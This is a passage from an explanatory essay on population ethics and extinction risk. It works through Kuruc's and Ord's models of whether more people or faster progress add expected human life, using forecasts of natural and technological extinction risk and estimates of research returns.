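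Kuruc concludes that a larger population is still better when the cause of extinction is uncertain, since it is better if the cause is exogenous and no worse if the cause is technology. But its advantage shrinks as technology accounts for more of the risk, and he thinks this should influence people's priorities.

### A world with two constant hazards

A simple model lets us check the formula and apply it to large changes in population. The calculations in this part follow from Kuruc's assumptions but are not results from his papers.

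Suppose that the population is constant at N, and that both hazards are constant and small. Humanity then runs an exogenous risk of x and an endogenous risk of h × N each year, for a total of x + hN. On average it lasts 1/(x + hN) years, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a particular number. Multiplying by N gives the expected total lives:

expected total lives = N / (x + hN)

The exogenous share is the exogenous part of the yearly risk:

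p_exo = x / (x + hN)

Now let someone live one extra person-year. That adds one person-year for certain, but it also carries a probability h of ending humanity and losing the rest of the future, which is N/(x + hN) person-years on average. The expected gain is:

1 − h × N / (x + hN) = x / (x + hN) = p_exo

So one more person-year adds p_exo person-years in expectation, as Kuruc's formula requires.

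If the population is 8 billion and h is one in ten trillion, the endogenous risk is 0.08 percent a year. Suppose the exogenous risk is also 0.08 percent a year, a figure chosen only to make p_exo one half. Humanity then lasts 625 years on average and lives 5 trillion person-years. An extra person-year has a one-in-ten-trillion chance of causing the loss of 5 trillion person-years. The expected loss is half a person-year, which leaves a net gain of half a person-year.

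Doubling the population changes the expected total to 2N/(x + 2hN), which is 2/(2 − p_exo) times the original total. Halving the population multiplies the original total by 1/(1 + p_exo).

| Exogenous share (p_exo) | Expected gain from one extra person-year | Doubling the population multiplies total lives by | Halving the population multiplies total lives by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
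| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With an exogenous share (p_exo) of 0.1, a world that always had twice as many people would have only 5 percent more human life in total. The increase is less than 10 percent because a larger population also runs a larger endogenous risk each year, which lowers p_exo and makes each further person worth less than the one before.

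In the numerical example, doubling the population to 16 billion raises the expected total from 5 trillion to 6.7 trillion person-years, while the expected length of history falls from 625 years to 417. The exogenous share of the extinction risk drops from a half to a third. Doubling the population again, to 32 billion, raises the total only to 8 trillion. However large the population grows, the expected total never exceeds 1/h, which is 10 trillion here.

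The same effect works in reverse for a shrinking population. If p_exo is 0.1 at 8 billion people, it is about 0.18 at 4 billion. Losing one person therefore reduces future life more in a small population than in a large one, though the reduction stays modest if nearly all the risk is endogenous.

### Moving history forward

Toby Ord's framework applies to any lasting change in humanity's future, and Kuruc's result follows from it as a special case. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. On one simple view, this value is the total wellbeing of everyone alive, but Ord allows other theories as long as the value of different periods can sensibly be added together. The curve's height is v₀ today and v_τ at τ, the date humanity ends. The area under the curve between today and τ is the value of humanity's future.

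An "advancement" moves the whole curve to the left by a short time, δt, so that everything people would have achieved comes that much sooner. To work out what this is worth, Ord divides the area into pieces:

- A is the strip between now and δt.
- B is the rest of the future, up to the original end date.
- C is a strip just after the original end date, showing what the next δt would have been like if humanity had survived.

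Without the advancement, humanity gets A + B. With it, humanity skips A. If the end date is fixed, people have time to reach C, so they get B + C. If the end comes sooner as well, they get only B. Each strip is δt wide and roughly as tall as the curve at that point, so the changes in value are approximately:

- fixed end date: (v_τ − v₀) × δt
- end date moves forward too: −v₀ × δt

These approximations are good for the changes people could realistically make. If the value of humanity changes by less than 5 percent a year, they give the size of the strips to within 5 percent for advancements of up to a year. Ord thinks that an advancement of even one year might take an effort comparable to a year's work by everyone alive, and that an advancement of days is more plausible.

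Neither the middle of the curve nor the length of the future affects the result, except that a longer future may give people time to reach a higher v_τ. Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* suggests that economists overlooked the importance of the ending because their models usually assume an infinite future, in which there is always more of the curve to bring forward. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme, since each year takes its benefits from the next, without end.

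If the kind of ending is uncertain, the expected value of a small advancement, per unit of time, is:

p_exo × (v_τ − v₀) − (1 − p_exo) × v₀ = p_exo × v_τ − v₀

Faster progress is therefore good if p_exo, the chance that the end is exogenous, is greater than v₀/v_τ, the value of a present year divided by the value of a final year. In a footnote to the essay, Ord considers the case where final years are ten times as good as present ones. Moving history forward by a year then adds value equal to nine present years if the end is exogenous and loses the value of one if it is endogenous, so the expected gain is zero when the chance of an exogenous end is 10 percent and positive above that. Ord calls this a promising way to defend the expected value of progress.

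The required probability of an exogenous end depends heavily on how good the final years are. It is 50 percent if they are twice as good as present years, and 1 percent if they are a hundred times as good. Ord thinks future centuries might be worth vastly more than this one, partly because humanity might spread to other planets, of which the Milky Way has more than 100 billion. If the final years were a billion times as valuable as present ones, the required probability would be only one in a billion. But most of that value would come from the number of people alive at the end, and not everyone agrees that a civilisation's value grows in proportion to its size. If humanity declined before the end, so that v_τ was lower than v₀, faster progress would do harm whether the end was exogenous or caused by technology.

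### Why Ord finds a loss where Kuruc finds none

In the June 2024 paper, Kuruc describes a larger population as a way of speeding up events in Ord's framework. Under an endogenous ending, a larger population still differs from faster progress alone because it adds lives that make up for the lost time.

In a world of 8.2 billion people, one extra person-year brings history forward by about four milliseconds, and a lethal invention arrives that much sooner. As a result, people lose a total of one person-year of life, exactly as much as the extra person has lived.

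If the population is constant, the two calculations can use the same units. Let u₀ be the wellbeing of a person-year today. We can then compare an extra person-year with an advancement that brings history forward by the same amount.

| | If the end is exogenous | If the end is endogenous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| History moves forward by one person-year, with nobody added | u_I − u₀ | −u₀ | p_exo × u_I − u₀ |
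| Somebody lives an extra person-year | u_I | 0 | p_exo × u_I |

The second row equals the first row plus u₀, the value of the extra year to the person who lives it. At Ord's break-even point, an extra person-year is therefore worth exactly as much as a present person-year. If p_exo is lower than that, faster progress on its own does harm, but an extra person still adds value as long as p_exo is above zero.

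The same reasoning applies to lasting changes. A permanently larger population corresponds to what Ord calls a speed-up, in which everything happens γ (gamma) times as fast from now on. Ord's example is a society that achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so γ is 1.01. Writing v̄ for the average height of the curve, Ord finds these approximate changes in value:

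- fixed end date: (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ
- end date moves forward too: −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ

If technology causes extinction, speeding up progress means humanity spends less time at every level of value. Suppose a lethal invention is 10,100 years away. A 1 percent speed-up brings it forward to year 10,000, and humanity loses 100 years of average quality.

If the population is 1 percent larger instead, history also runs 1 percent faster, but 1 percent more people live through each year of it. If the value of a year is proportional to the number of people who live in it, the curve becomes narrower and taller by the same factor, γ, and its area stays the same. The larger population then exactly cancels the harm of the speed-up. This calculation is not in Ord's chapter.

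If the end date is fixed, making the curve taller adds to the gain instead. For small changes, the gain from a larger population is about (γ − 1) × v_τ × τ. If life never improves (v_τ equals v̄), a speed-up alone adds nothing, but a larger population still adds value in proportion to its size. This fits Kuruc's view that, under an exogenous ending, a larger population is valuable mainly for its extra lives.

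Ord's result still applies if people speed up research by building better laboratories or by moving a larger share of the population into research, because neither adds lives.

### Objections to Ord's argument

A reader in the online discussion *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* objected that Ord doesn't discount the future. If people give less weight to later value, the loss at the end of history may count for almost nothing, and faster progress looks good again. Ord had anticipated this objection in the essay, replying that the case for progress would then amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today", which is much less than its supporters want to claim.

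Discounting would strengthen the case for larger populations too. Kuruc asks whether there is any reason to prefer a history that takes 500,000 years to one that takes a million, if both contain the same number of person-years. People who prefer value to come sooner would say yes, but Kuruc leaves the question open. Another contributor to the online discussion suggested a small discount for the chance that humanity will not survive. But the constant-hazard model already accounts for that chance, so a discount would count it twice.

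Ord's conclusion about endogenous endings also depends on the present being good. If v₀ is negative, losing a year at that value is a benefit. Some readers of the essay think v₀ is negative because the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives. They also expect progress to end factory farming. Ord accepted that they could be right, but pointed out that their argument is very different from the usual case for progress. Kuruc's formula doesn't require the present to be good, because u₀ cancels out.

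Others doubt that a burst of progress today would affect the distant future. If its effects faded within a few centuries, it could not bring forward an extinction thousands of years away. Ord answered that the quality of life in the year 3000 will depend mainly on what people have achieved by then, and little on the date itself. A civilisation that got a year ahead in every respect would have no obvious reason to fall back to its old schedule. The growth model in Kuruc's papers supports Ord, because time has no effect of its own in the model and knowledge, once gained, is permanent. The objection is stronger if knowledge can fade.

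A more serious difficulty, which Ord raises in the chapter, is that moving history forward might also let people skip some danger. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk of extinction this year and, if it survives, has a future worth 10,000 years like this one. An advancement that skips both the year and its risk loses the value of one such year but gains 0.1 percent of 10,000, which is ten. So avoiding even a small annual risk can be worth more than the year itself, because the risk threatens everything that comes later.

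People can skip the danger only if it is a state risk that progress would end. The yearly hazard then shifts earlier, and people avoid the hazard of the skipped period. With a transition risk, humanity's chance of still being alive at each date shifts earlier along with everything else. Ord models an endogenous end this way.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the main economic argument that faster progress is safer. They argue that speeding up all kinds of technology may raise the yearly risk in the short run but lower the chance that a man-made catastrophe ever happens. Humanity spends less time at each level of technology, and richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety, so growth can bring a low-risk period sooner. Ord would welcome such a case, but notes that it rests on a longer future, whereas the standard case for progress rests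 on better lives at each date. Supporters of the safety argument would have to show that progress removes more danger than it creates.

Another defence of growth is that a society that stops advancing will start to decline. Ord agrees that progress may be better than stagnation even if it eventually leads to extinction, but this doesn't settle whether faster progress is better than slower progress. Ord points out that if steady growth of 3 to 5 percent a year keeps society stable, it may be good to speed up an economy growing at 2 percent but bad to speed up one already growing at 5 percent.

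*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* accepts Ord's framework but argues that futures with exogenous endings are more valuable than those that end in self-destruction. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably concentrated in one place, badly governed and short-lived. One that lasts until something outside its control ends it has probably spread widely and made better decisions. Most of the value would then be in futures with exogenous endings, where faster progress helps, so people should favour it even if the two kinds of ending are equally likely.

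This is a good reason to expect a high v_τ, and also a high u_I, because both refer to the end of histories that end exogenously. But it is a mistake to compare the total value of each kind of future, because under an endogenous ending, faster progress removes one present year for each year of advancement, however good or bad the rest of that future is. Endogenous endings also don't have to come earlier. In the constant-hazard model, the expected date of extinction is the same for both kinds, and an asteroid could end history before people can make a lethal invention.

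The same essay also considers how its argument could fail. If endogenous endings are 15 times as likely as exogenous ones, and futures with exogenous endings are only 10 times as valuable, it concludes that people should slow progress down. Ord's formula gives the same result if final years are 10 times as good as present ones. Faster progress then gains the value of nine present years in one case out of 16 and loses the value of one in the other 15, an average loss of three-eighths of a present year. At those odds, faster progress is worthwhile only if final years are more than 16 times as good as present ones.

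## How much of the risk is exogenous?

An extra person is worth more if something exogenous is more likely to be what eventually ends humanity. Nobody seems to have asked forecasters to estimate this probability, p_exo. They have estimated the chance that humanity goes extinct or suffers a lesser catastrophe before 2100, and a few have also estimated how much of that risk is natural. Kuruc relies on these estimates when he guesses that a larger population probably only speeds up history.

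### Forecasts for this century

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the latest forecasts, made in May and June 2026 by a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. The panel estimated the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI. If progress is slow, the figure for AI is 2 percent.

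These numbers are of limited use for p_exo, because the published results don't separate natural causes from other dangers such as nuclear war, and because losing a tenth of humanity is very different from extinction. Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, give the two outcomes very different odds. By October 2025, about 1,800 of them had answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), with a combined forecast of 1 percent. At the same time, Metaculus users gave a 33 percent chance that the population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100.

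*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a higher Metaculus figure from March 2026, a mean of 5 percent by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. That figure includes near-extinction. The paper also quotes a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because no forecaster will be around to lose points if humanity dies out.

AI researchers are more pessimistic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. The mean among the audience at the Harvard event was 50.5 percent before the discussion, though people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Both questions include outcomes in which people survive but lose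 control over their future. Those outcomes might be terrible, but the survivors would still add person-years.

The latest estimate we have of the risk of natural extinction comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in particular dangers, and they had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. Kuruc reports the median forecasts for extinction by 2100. Dividing the forecast for natural extinction by the forecast for extinction from any cause gives the exogenous share of the risk.

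| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from non-anthropogenic causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Non-anthropogenic share of the total | 0.4% | 0.07% |

If p_exo equaled those shares and never changed, the constant-hazard formula implies that doubling the population would raise expected total lives by only about 0.2 percent on the superforecasters' figures and 0.03 percent on the experts'.

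The two groups agree about natural risks, so the sixfold difference between their shares comes entirely from disagreement about human-caused dangers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion left both sides about where they had started. There is also little reason yet to trust one group over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups' answers to 38 short-term questions with what had happened by mid-2025, and found that they had done about equally well. But a good record over three years is weak evidence that a group's forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

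Individual forecasts also vary enormously around the medians. According to *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, about one in 20 forecasts of extinction risk was below one in eight million a year, roughly a thousandth of the superforecasters' median.

### How we know that natural risk is low

The figure of 0.004 percent is a judgement, but there is independent evidence that it is about right. The obvious method is to list the natural dangers and add up their probabilities, but the list might leave something out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead use the fact that humanity is still here. If the annual risk of natural extinction is a constant μ (mu), the probability of surviving for t years is:

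e^(−μt)

If μ were high, humanity would have been extremely unlikely to survive this long. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the genus *Homo* for about 2 million. The last column below gives each annual risk as a risk per century.

| Annual risk | Length of survival | Chance of surviving that long | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 200,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.7% |
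| 1 in 87,000 | 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 0.01% |

The true risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 870,000. The tournament's 0.004 percent works out to about 1 in 2 million a year, which is below both limits.

How large the exogenous share could be depends on the limit used. At 1 in 14,000 a year, natural causes could account for more than half of the superforecasters' 1 percent. The record of our own species is therefore too short to show that the share is tiny. The longer record of our genus is imperfect evidence, because a genus can survive while species within it die out. But individual species of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) also lasted a long time, with a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record.

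A more fundamental objection is that only survivors can study their own survival. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, any species that studies its past will find at least 200,000 safe years, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that this holds only if science can't develop early. Suppose science takes a million years to develop on average, with a lot of variation, and species typically die out after 1,000 years. The few that developed science would have done so unusually fast, after about 1,000 years, so their pasts would be short. Humanity's past is long, so it is still evidence against a high risk. In their simplest model, correcting for survivorship changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

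The correction is much larger if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a nearly fixed time implausible, partly because people in some parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

The frequency of known natural disasters also suggests that the exogenous risk is low. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. Flood basalts, the vast lava flows linked to several mass extinctions, come every 20 to 30 million years. Smaller supervolcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the greatest eruption of the past 2 million years. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* derives an upper limit of about one in a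 billion a year for cosmic disasters that would destroy the planet.

Astronomers can also look for the next asteroid directly. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that they have worked out the paths of 95 percent of the asteroids more than 1 km across, and cites Toby Ord's 2020 estimate that the chance of one hitting the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. Impacts of that size happen about once in 500,000 years, so the chance in an average century is 1 in 5,000. The coming century is about 24 times safer because astronomers have checked most of the large asteroids and found none on course to hit, but they can't give the same assurance about the distant future.

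Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is the best-known attempt to compare every danger on one scale. He estimates a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, with AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. All the natural risks together make up roughly a thousandth of the total. Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes permanent collapse or tyranny as well as extinction, so 1 in 6 is too high as an estimate of extinction alone.

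These estimates are personal judgements. *Summary of The Precipice* explains that Ord starts from an initial impression of each risk instead of assuming that it is negligible until strong evidence appears. He says that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls this surprisingly precise for such a subject. *Exaggerating the risks* argues that he gives too little support for his figures on pandemics, especially engineered ones. If the critics are right and human-caused risk is much lower, the natural share is higher. But even if the total risk were a tenth of Ord's estimate, the natural share would be only about 1 percent.

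### Why anthropogenic doesn't mean endogenous

These forecasts classify dangers by who causes them, with "anthropogenic" meaning caused by people. A danger is endogenous if it comes sooner when there are more people or when they make discoveries faster. Many dangers, such as a lethal invention, are both anthropogenic and endogenous, but others are only one.

| Danger | Do people cause it? | Effect of doubling the population | How it counts |
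|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that nobody can deflect | No | Yearly risk stays the same | Exogenous |
| Asteroid that people could learn to deflect | No | Yearly risk falls sooner | Exogenous, with an extra gain |
| New natural pathogen | No | Yearly risk doubles, or more than doubles if crowding helps the disease spread | Endogenous |
| War between existing nuclear arsenals | Yes | Yearly risk stays about the same | Mostly exogenous |
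| Lethal invention | Yes | Invention comes in half the time | Endogenous |
| Birth rate that stays too low | Yes | Twice as many person-years before the last death | Like exogenous |

Pathogens are the clearest case of a natural danger that depends on the size of the human population. Each person-year brings some chance of contact with a new pathogen, which trade and travel then spread around the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 percent of the indigenous people of the Americas after European colonists brought new diseases. He therefore counts natural pandemics as endogenous, and Ord doesn't class them as natural risks either.

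Humanity's long survival is also weaker evidence about disease than about asteroids, since for most of that time people lived in small, scattered groups. But it is still some evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if natural disease now had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ending humanity, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be, so most of that risk would come from the way people live now.

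*Variation in the extinction risk predictions* notes that the tournament's figure for non-anthropogenic extinction excludes natural pathogens. Someone who disagrees with this classification could add Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, which would raise the natural risk from 0.004 to about 0.014 percent, and its share of the superforecasters' total extinction risk from 0.4 to about 1.4 percent.

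Nuclear war is harder to classify. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord lists it as an endogenous ending, because progress made it possible. That is right if we imagine speeding up history from the beginning, since nuclear weapons would then have come sooner. But they have already been invented, and the risk from now on depends mainly on how long the arsenals exist and how a few governments behave.

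The history of nuclear arsenals supports this. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the world had over 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 by 2023, while the population grew throughout.

The yearly risk can also jump for reasons unrelated to population. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction.

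Nuclear war would not be wholly exogenous if a larger population brought more nuclear states or deadlier weapons. But counting all of it as exogenous, at Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, raises the exogenous share of his total risk from about 0.1 percent to about 0.7 percent.

Some dangers combine a natural trigger with a human response. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The risks from asteroids and arsenals both grow with time, so the combined risk would be exogenous too, even though people would cause nearly all of the deaths.

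The last row of the table, a birth rate that stays too low, is human-caused, but in Kuruc's analysis it is exogenous, like an asteroid. A population that shrinks at a steady rate forever lives 10 percent more person-years if it starts out 10 percent larger. The tournament counted 99 percent or more of this century's risk as anthropogenic, but the endogenous share could be smaller because some human-caused risks are exogenous.

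### From this century to the end of history

Reclassifying a few dangers as exogenous or technology-caused leaves the exogenous share at around 1 percent. Using this century's share as p_exo introduces far more uncertainty, because p_exo concerns whatever finally ends humanity, whether in this century or a million years from now.

The superforecasters gave humanity a 99 percent chance of reaching 2100, and the experts gave it 94 percent, so their forecasts describe how history ends in only 1 to 6 percent of cases. They are therefore compatible with almost any value of p_exo, from about 0.004 percent if every later ending is endogenous to 94 percent (experts) or 99 percent (superforecasters) if every later ending is exogenous.

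Suppose humanity faces one technological danger, such as the arrival of a very powerful AI, that has a one in six chance of causing extinction. If humanity survives it, only natural causes can end it after that. If we ignore the slight chance that an asteroid comes first, p_exo is five-sixths, or 83 percent, even though technology accounts for nearly all of the risk this century.

In this world, a larger population is very valuable. Suppose that the danger comes after 800 billion more person-years, which is 100 years for 8 billion people or 50 years for 16 billion. If it kills everyone, both populations have lived the same 800 billion person-years. If it doesn't, each faces a natural extinction risk of, say, 1 in 870,000 a year and survives for 870,000 years on average. That is about 7 quadrillion person-years for 8 billion people and 14 quadrillion for 16 billion. Multiplying by the five-sixths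 chance of surviving the danger gives expected totals of about 5.8 and 11.6 quadrillion.

Doubling the population therefore almost doubles expected total lives. The constant-hazard formula would give an increase of only 71 percent at the same p_exo, because it assumes that the larger population faces a higher technological risk indefinitely, whereas here that risk ends after the first century.

A larger population adds almost nothing only if new technological dangers keep arising until one of them ends humanity. If each new danger has a one in six chance of doing so, the probability that humanity survives them all, and so eventually dies out from an exogenous cause, falls as follows.

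| Number of dangers | Probability of an exogenous ending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 30 | 0.4% |

It takes about 30 such dangers to bring p_exo down to the superforecasters' share for this century. If the dangers shrink over time, even an endless series may not bring it that low. For example, if the risk is one in six this century and halves every century after that, humanity has a 70 percent chance of never being driven extinct by technology.

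Kuruc's best guess of neutrality assumes that discoveries come in proportion to population and that human-caused risks are much greater than natural ones. His evidence for the second assumption is the tournament's forecasts, which run to 2100. But neutrality requires technological danger to recur until it causes extinction, and the forecasts don't show that it will.

The guess could still be right, because natural risk is so low that even a small technological risk would far exceed it. In the example with one great danger, suppose that some technological risk remains afterwards, and that natural risk is again 1 in 870,000 a year and the population constant.

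| Technological risk that remains, per century | p_exo |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 0.01% (about equal to the natural risk) | 42% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |

A lasting technological risk of 1 percent a century would be very low by the standards of today's forecasts, but over the long run it would make extinction from technology almost certain. If that risk rises with population, p_exo can be high only if the risk falls to about the level of the risk from asteroids and volcanoes and stays there. If the risk instead came from a standoff between two arsenals, it would count as exogenous and p_exo would stay high.

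Technological danger could fall that far for several reasons. *Extinction risk and longtermism* treats asteroids and nuclear war as state risks, but the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people as a transition risk. If such machines turn out to be impossible, or if people survive their arrival, the same danger need not return every century. Some suspected dangers may not be real. The essay quotes Talbot Page, who wrote that for a hypothesis of this kind "there is only one 'trial.'" A well-disposed superintelligence or settlements on other planets might also protect humanity from other threats.

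Treating a transition risk as a constant yearly risk can lead to very pessimistic results. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years.

On the other hand, people may keep inventing dangerous things for as long as they invent anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies not yet developed may well pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. Even if people survive AI, a later technology could still cause their extinction, unless AI or something else gives them lasting protection.

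Nobody has a good way to choose between these two futures. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why 5 percent and not 0.5 or 50, the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgement, that 0.5 percent would be too low, and that the true figure might well be above 10.

Even at the lower figure, a 5 percent chance that humanity becomes safe from its own technology, p_exo is at least 5 percent if only exogenous endings remain after that. This is more than 12 times the superforecasters' share for this century. An extra person-year lived today would then add at least a twentieth of a person-year in expectation.

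A permanently larger population would gain far more, because nearly all the expected lives are in the safe futures. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a safe future with only the natural risk, and that humanity otherwise faces a one in six risk of extinction every century. In the dangerous futures, humanity lasts about 600 years on average, so a constant population of 8 billion lives roughly 5 trillion person-years. The same population lives 7 quadrillion in a safe future, so a 5 percent chance of one contributes 350 trillion expected person-years. Permanently doubling the population adds nothing in the dangerous futures, but it adds another 350 trillion in the safe ones, which almost doubles the expected total.

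## What if people and ideas do not arrive at the same rate?

The exogenous share of extinction risk determines the value of an extra person only if discoveries are exactly proportional to population, meaning that research returns (λ) equal 1. In that case, a larger population gains nothing if technology causes extinction, so its value depends on how likely exogenous extinction is. Doubling the population speeds up discovery by only 68 percent if λ is 0.75, so people arrive faster than ideas, and by 138 percent if λ is 1.25, so ideas arrive faster than people. Kuruc accepts that his exact result holds only when λ is 1.

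### Duplication and collaboration

There are good reasons why λ could be below or above 1. People who work at the same time may unknowingly solve the same problem, which wastes effort and lowers λ. But they can also talk to one another, and may get further together than they would in different centuries, which raises λ.

Kuruc suspects that collaboration matters more in small populations and duplication in large ones, and says it is unclear which matters more at today's size. No single value of λ can describe this shift. Taken literally, a λ below 1 means that people would discover most if they lived one at a time, and a λ above 1 means that they would discover most if they all lived at once. Neither is believable, so it is safer to use λ only for moderate changes in population.

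For a constant population, the technology in person-year i becomes:

A(i) = (βθ × N^(λ−1) × i + A₀^β)^(1/β)

The only new term is N^(λ−1), which equals 1 when λ is 1. In the earlier example, where β is 2 and λ is 1, productivity reaches 2 in person-year 100,000 whether 100 or 500 people are alive. If we set θ so that productivity stays the same for the 100 people, the 500 people reach 1.73 in that person-year if λ is 0.75, and 2.34 if λ is 1.25.

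If duplication is the stronger force, the nth person born in the larger world has worse technology than the nth person born in the smaller one. The larger world still has better technology on any given date, but more people have lived there before each discovery is made. Economists usually conclude the opposite from the non-rivalry of ideas.

### Where the figure of 0.75 comes from

Kuruc takes the λ of 0.75 in a numerical example from two earlier studies, but neither estimated it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much research it takes to keep productivity growing. They found that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had been stable or falling. Their main calculations set λ at 1, and the growth produced by a given amount of research then halves every 13 years. They use 0.75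 only to check their conclusion, which still holds, with growth halving every 17 years. They also note that there is "no consensus" on the right value, and that the economist Michael Kremer had considered values above 1.

The second study is Charles Jones's work on population decline. Jones set λ at 1 in the 2020 version and remarked that 0.75 was possible. He used 0.75 in the version published two years later.

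The historical record can't easily show whether people and ideas arrive at the same rate, because two different causes could explain the same decline in research productivity. The remaining ideas may be harder to find (a high β), or a growing number of researchers may be duplicating one another's work (a low λ). Jones reports that the case studies fit a β of about 3 if λ is 1, and about 2 if λ is 0.75. Long-run growth in these models depends on λ divided by β, which is roughly a third either way, so someone forecasting growth can leave λ uncertain. But λ alone determines whether people or ideas arrive faster, so the uncertainty matters a great deal here.

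Evidence from companies doesn't help much either. Kuruc cites research by Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr that found diminishing returns, but doubts that it applies to whole populations. A company that doubles its laboratory, or a country that moves more of its workers into research, draws on a fixed pool of talent, whereas a country with twice as many people has twice as many talented people. Bloom and colleagues add that duplication is probably worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows slowly. Populations change slowly, so the relevant λ may be closer to 1 than short-run studies suggest. Kuruc knows of no strong evidence on whether λ is above or below 1.

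### More lives before a lethal invention

Suppose that a lethal invention takes a fixed amount of research, R. A population of N does N^λ units of research a year, so it makes the invention after R/N^λ years. Multiplying by N gives the number of person-years it lives first:

person-years before the invention = R × N^(1−λ)

This formula and the figures below follow from Kuruc's model but do not appear in his papers. The last two columns assume that 100 people would make the invention in year 1,000, after 100,000 person-years.

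| Research returns (λ) | Effect of doubling the population on total lives | Year of extinction with 500 people | Person-years lived by 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% more | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.75 | 19% more | 299 | 149,500 |
| 1 | No change | 200 | 100,000 |
| 1.25 | 16% fewer | 134 | 66,900 |

The case for having more people is stronger when progress depends less on the number of people. If population size had no effect on research, the invention would come in year 1,000 either way, and 500 people would live five times as many person-years before it as 100 people would.

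Duplication makes each discovery come later in the order of births. This is bad for people if the discovery is helpful, but it gives humanity more person-years if the discovery is lethal. The average standard of living doesn't change, because both histories begin with the same technology and end at the same lethal level, and the larger population spreads the same rise in technology evenly over more person-years.

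Collaboration has the opposite effect. If contemporaries help one another, a larger population also does more research per person. As in Toby Ord's framework, this reduces the number of people who ever live when technology causes extinction. With λ above 1, this loss is greater than the number of lives the larger population adds.

Because nobody knows λ, the two possibilities partly offset each other. If λ were equally likely to be 0.75 or 1.25, doubling the population would raise expected total lives by about 1.5 percent.

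The value of a single extra person-year changes too. When λ is 1, somebody who lives one extra year brings the lethal invention forward just enough to cost everyone else one person-year between them. In general the cost is λ person-years, so at 0.75 the net gain is a quarter of a person-year. If the population is constant, and all the endogenous risk comes from lethal inventions, the constant-hazard model gives:

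expected gain from an extra person-year = 1 − λ × (1 − p_exo)

| λ | Exogenous share of 0.4% | Exogenous share of 10% | Exogenous share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The first share, 0.4 percent, is the superforecasters' figure for this century. With a share that low, a tiny departure from λ = 1 matters more than all the exogenous dangers together. A λ of 0.996 would double the value of an extra person-year. Kuruc's best guess, that a larger population only speeds up history, therefore requires both a low exogenous share and a λ very close to 1. Nobody has measured λ nearly that precisely.

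### Rogue actors and asteroids

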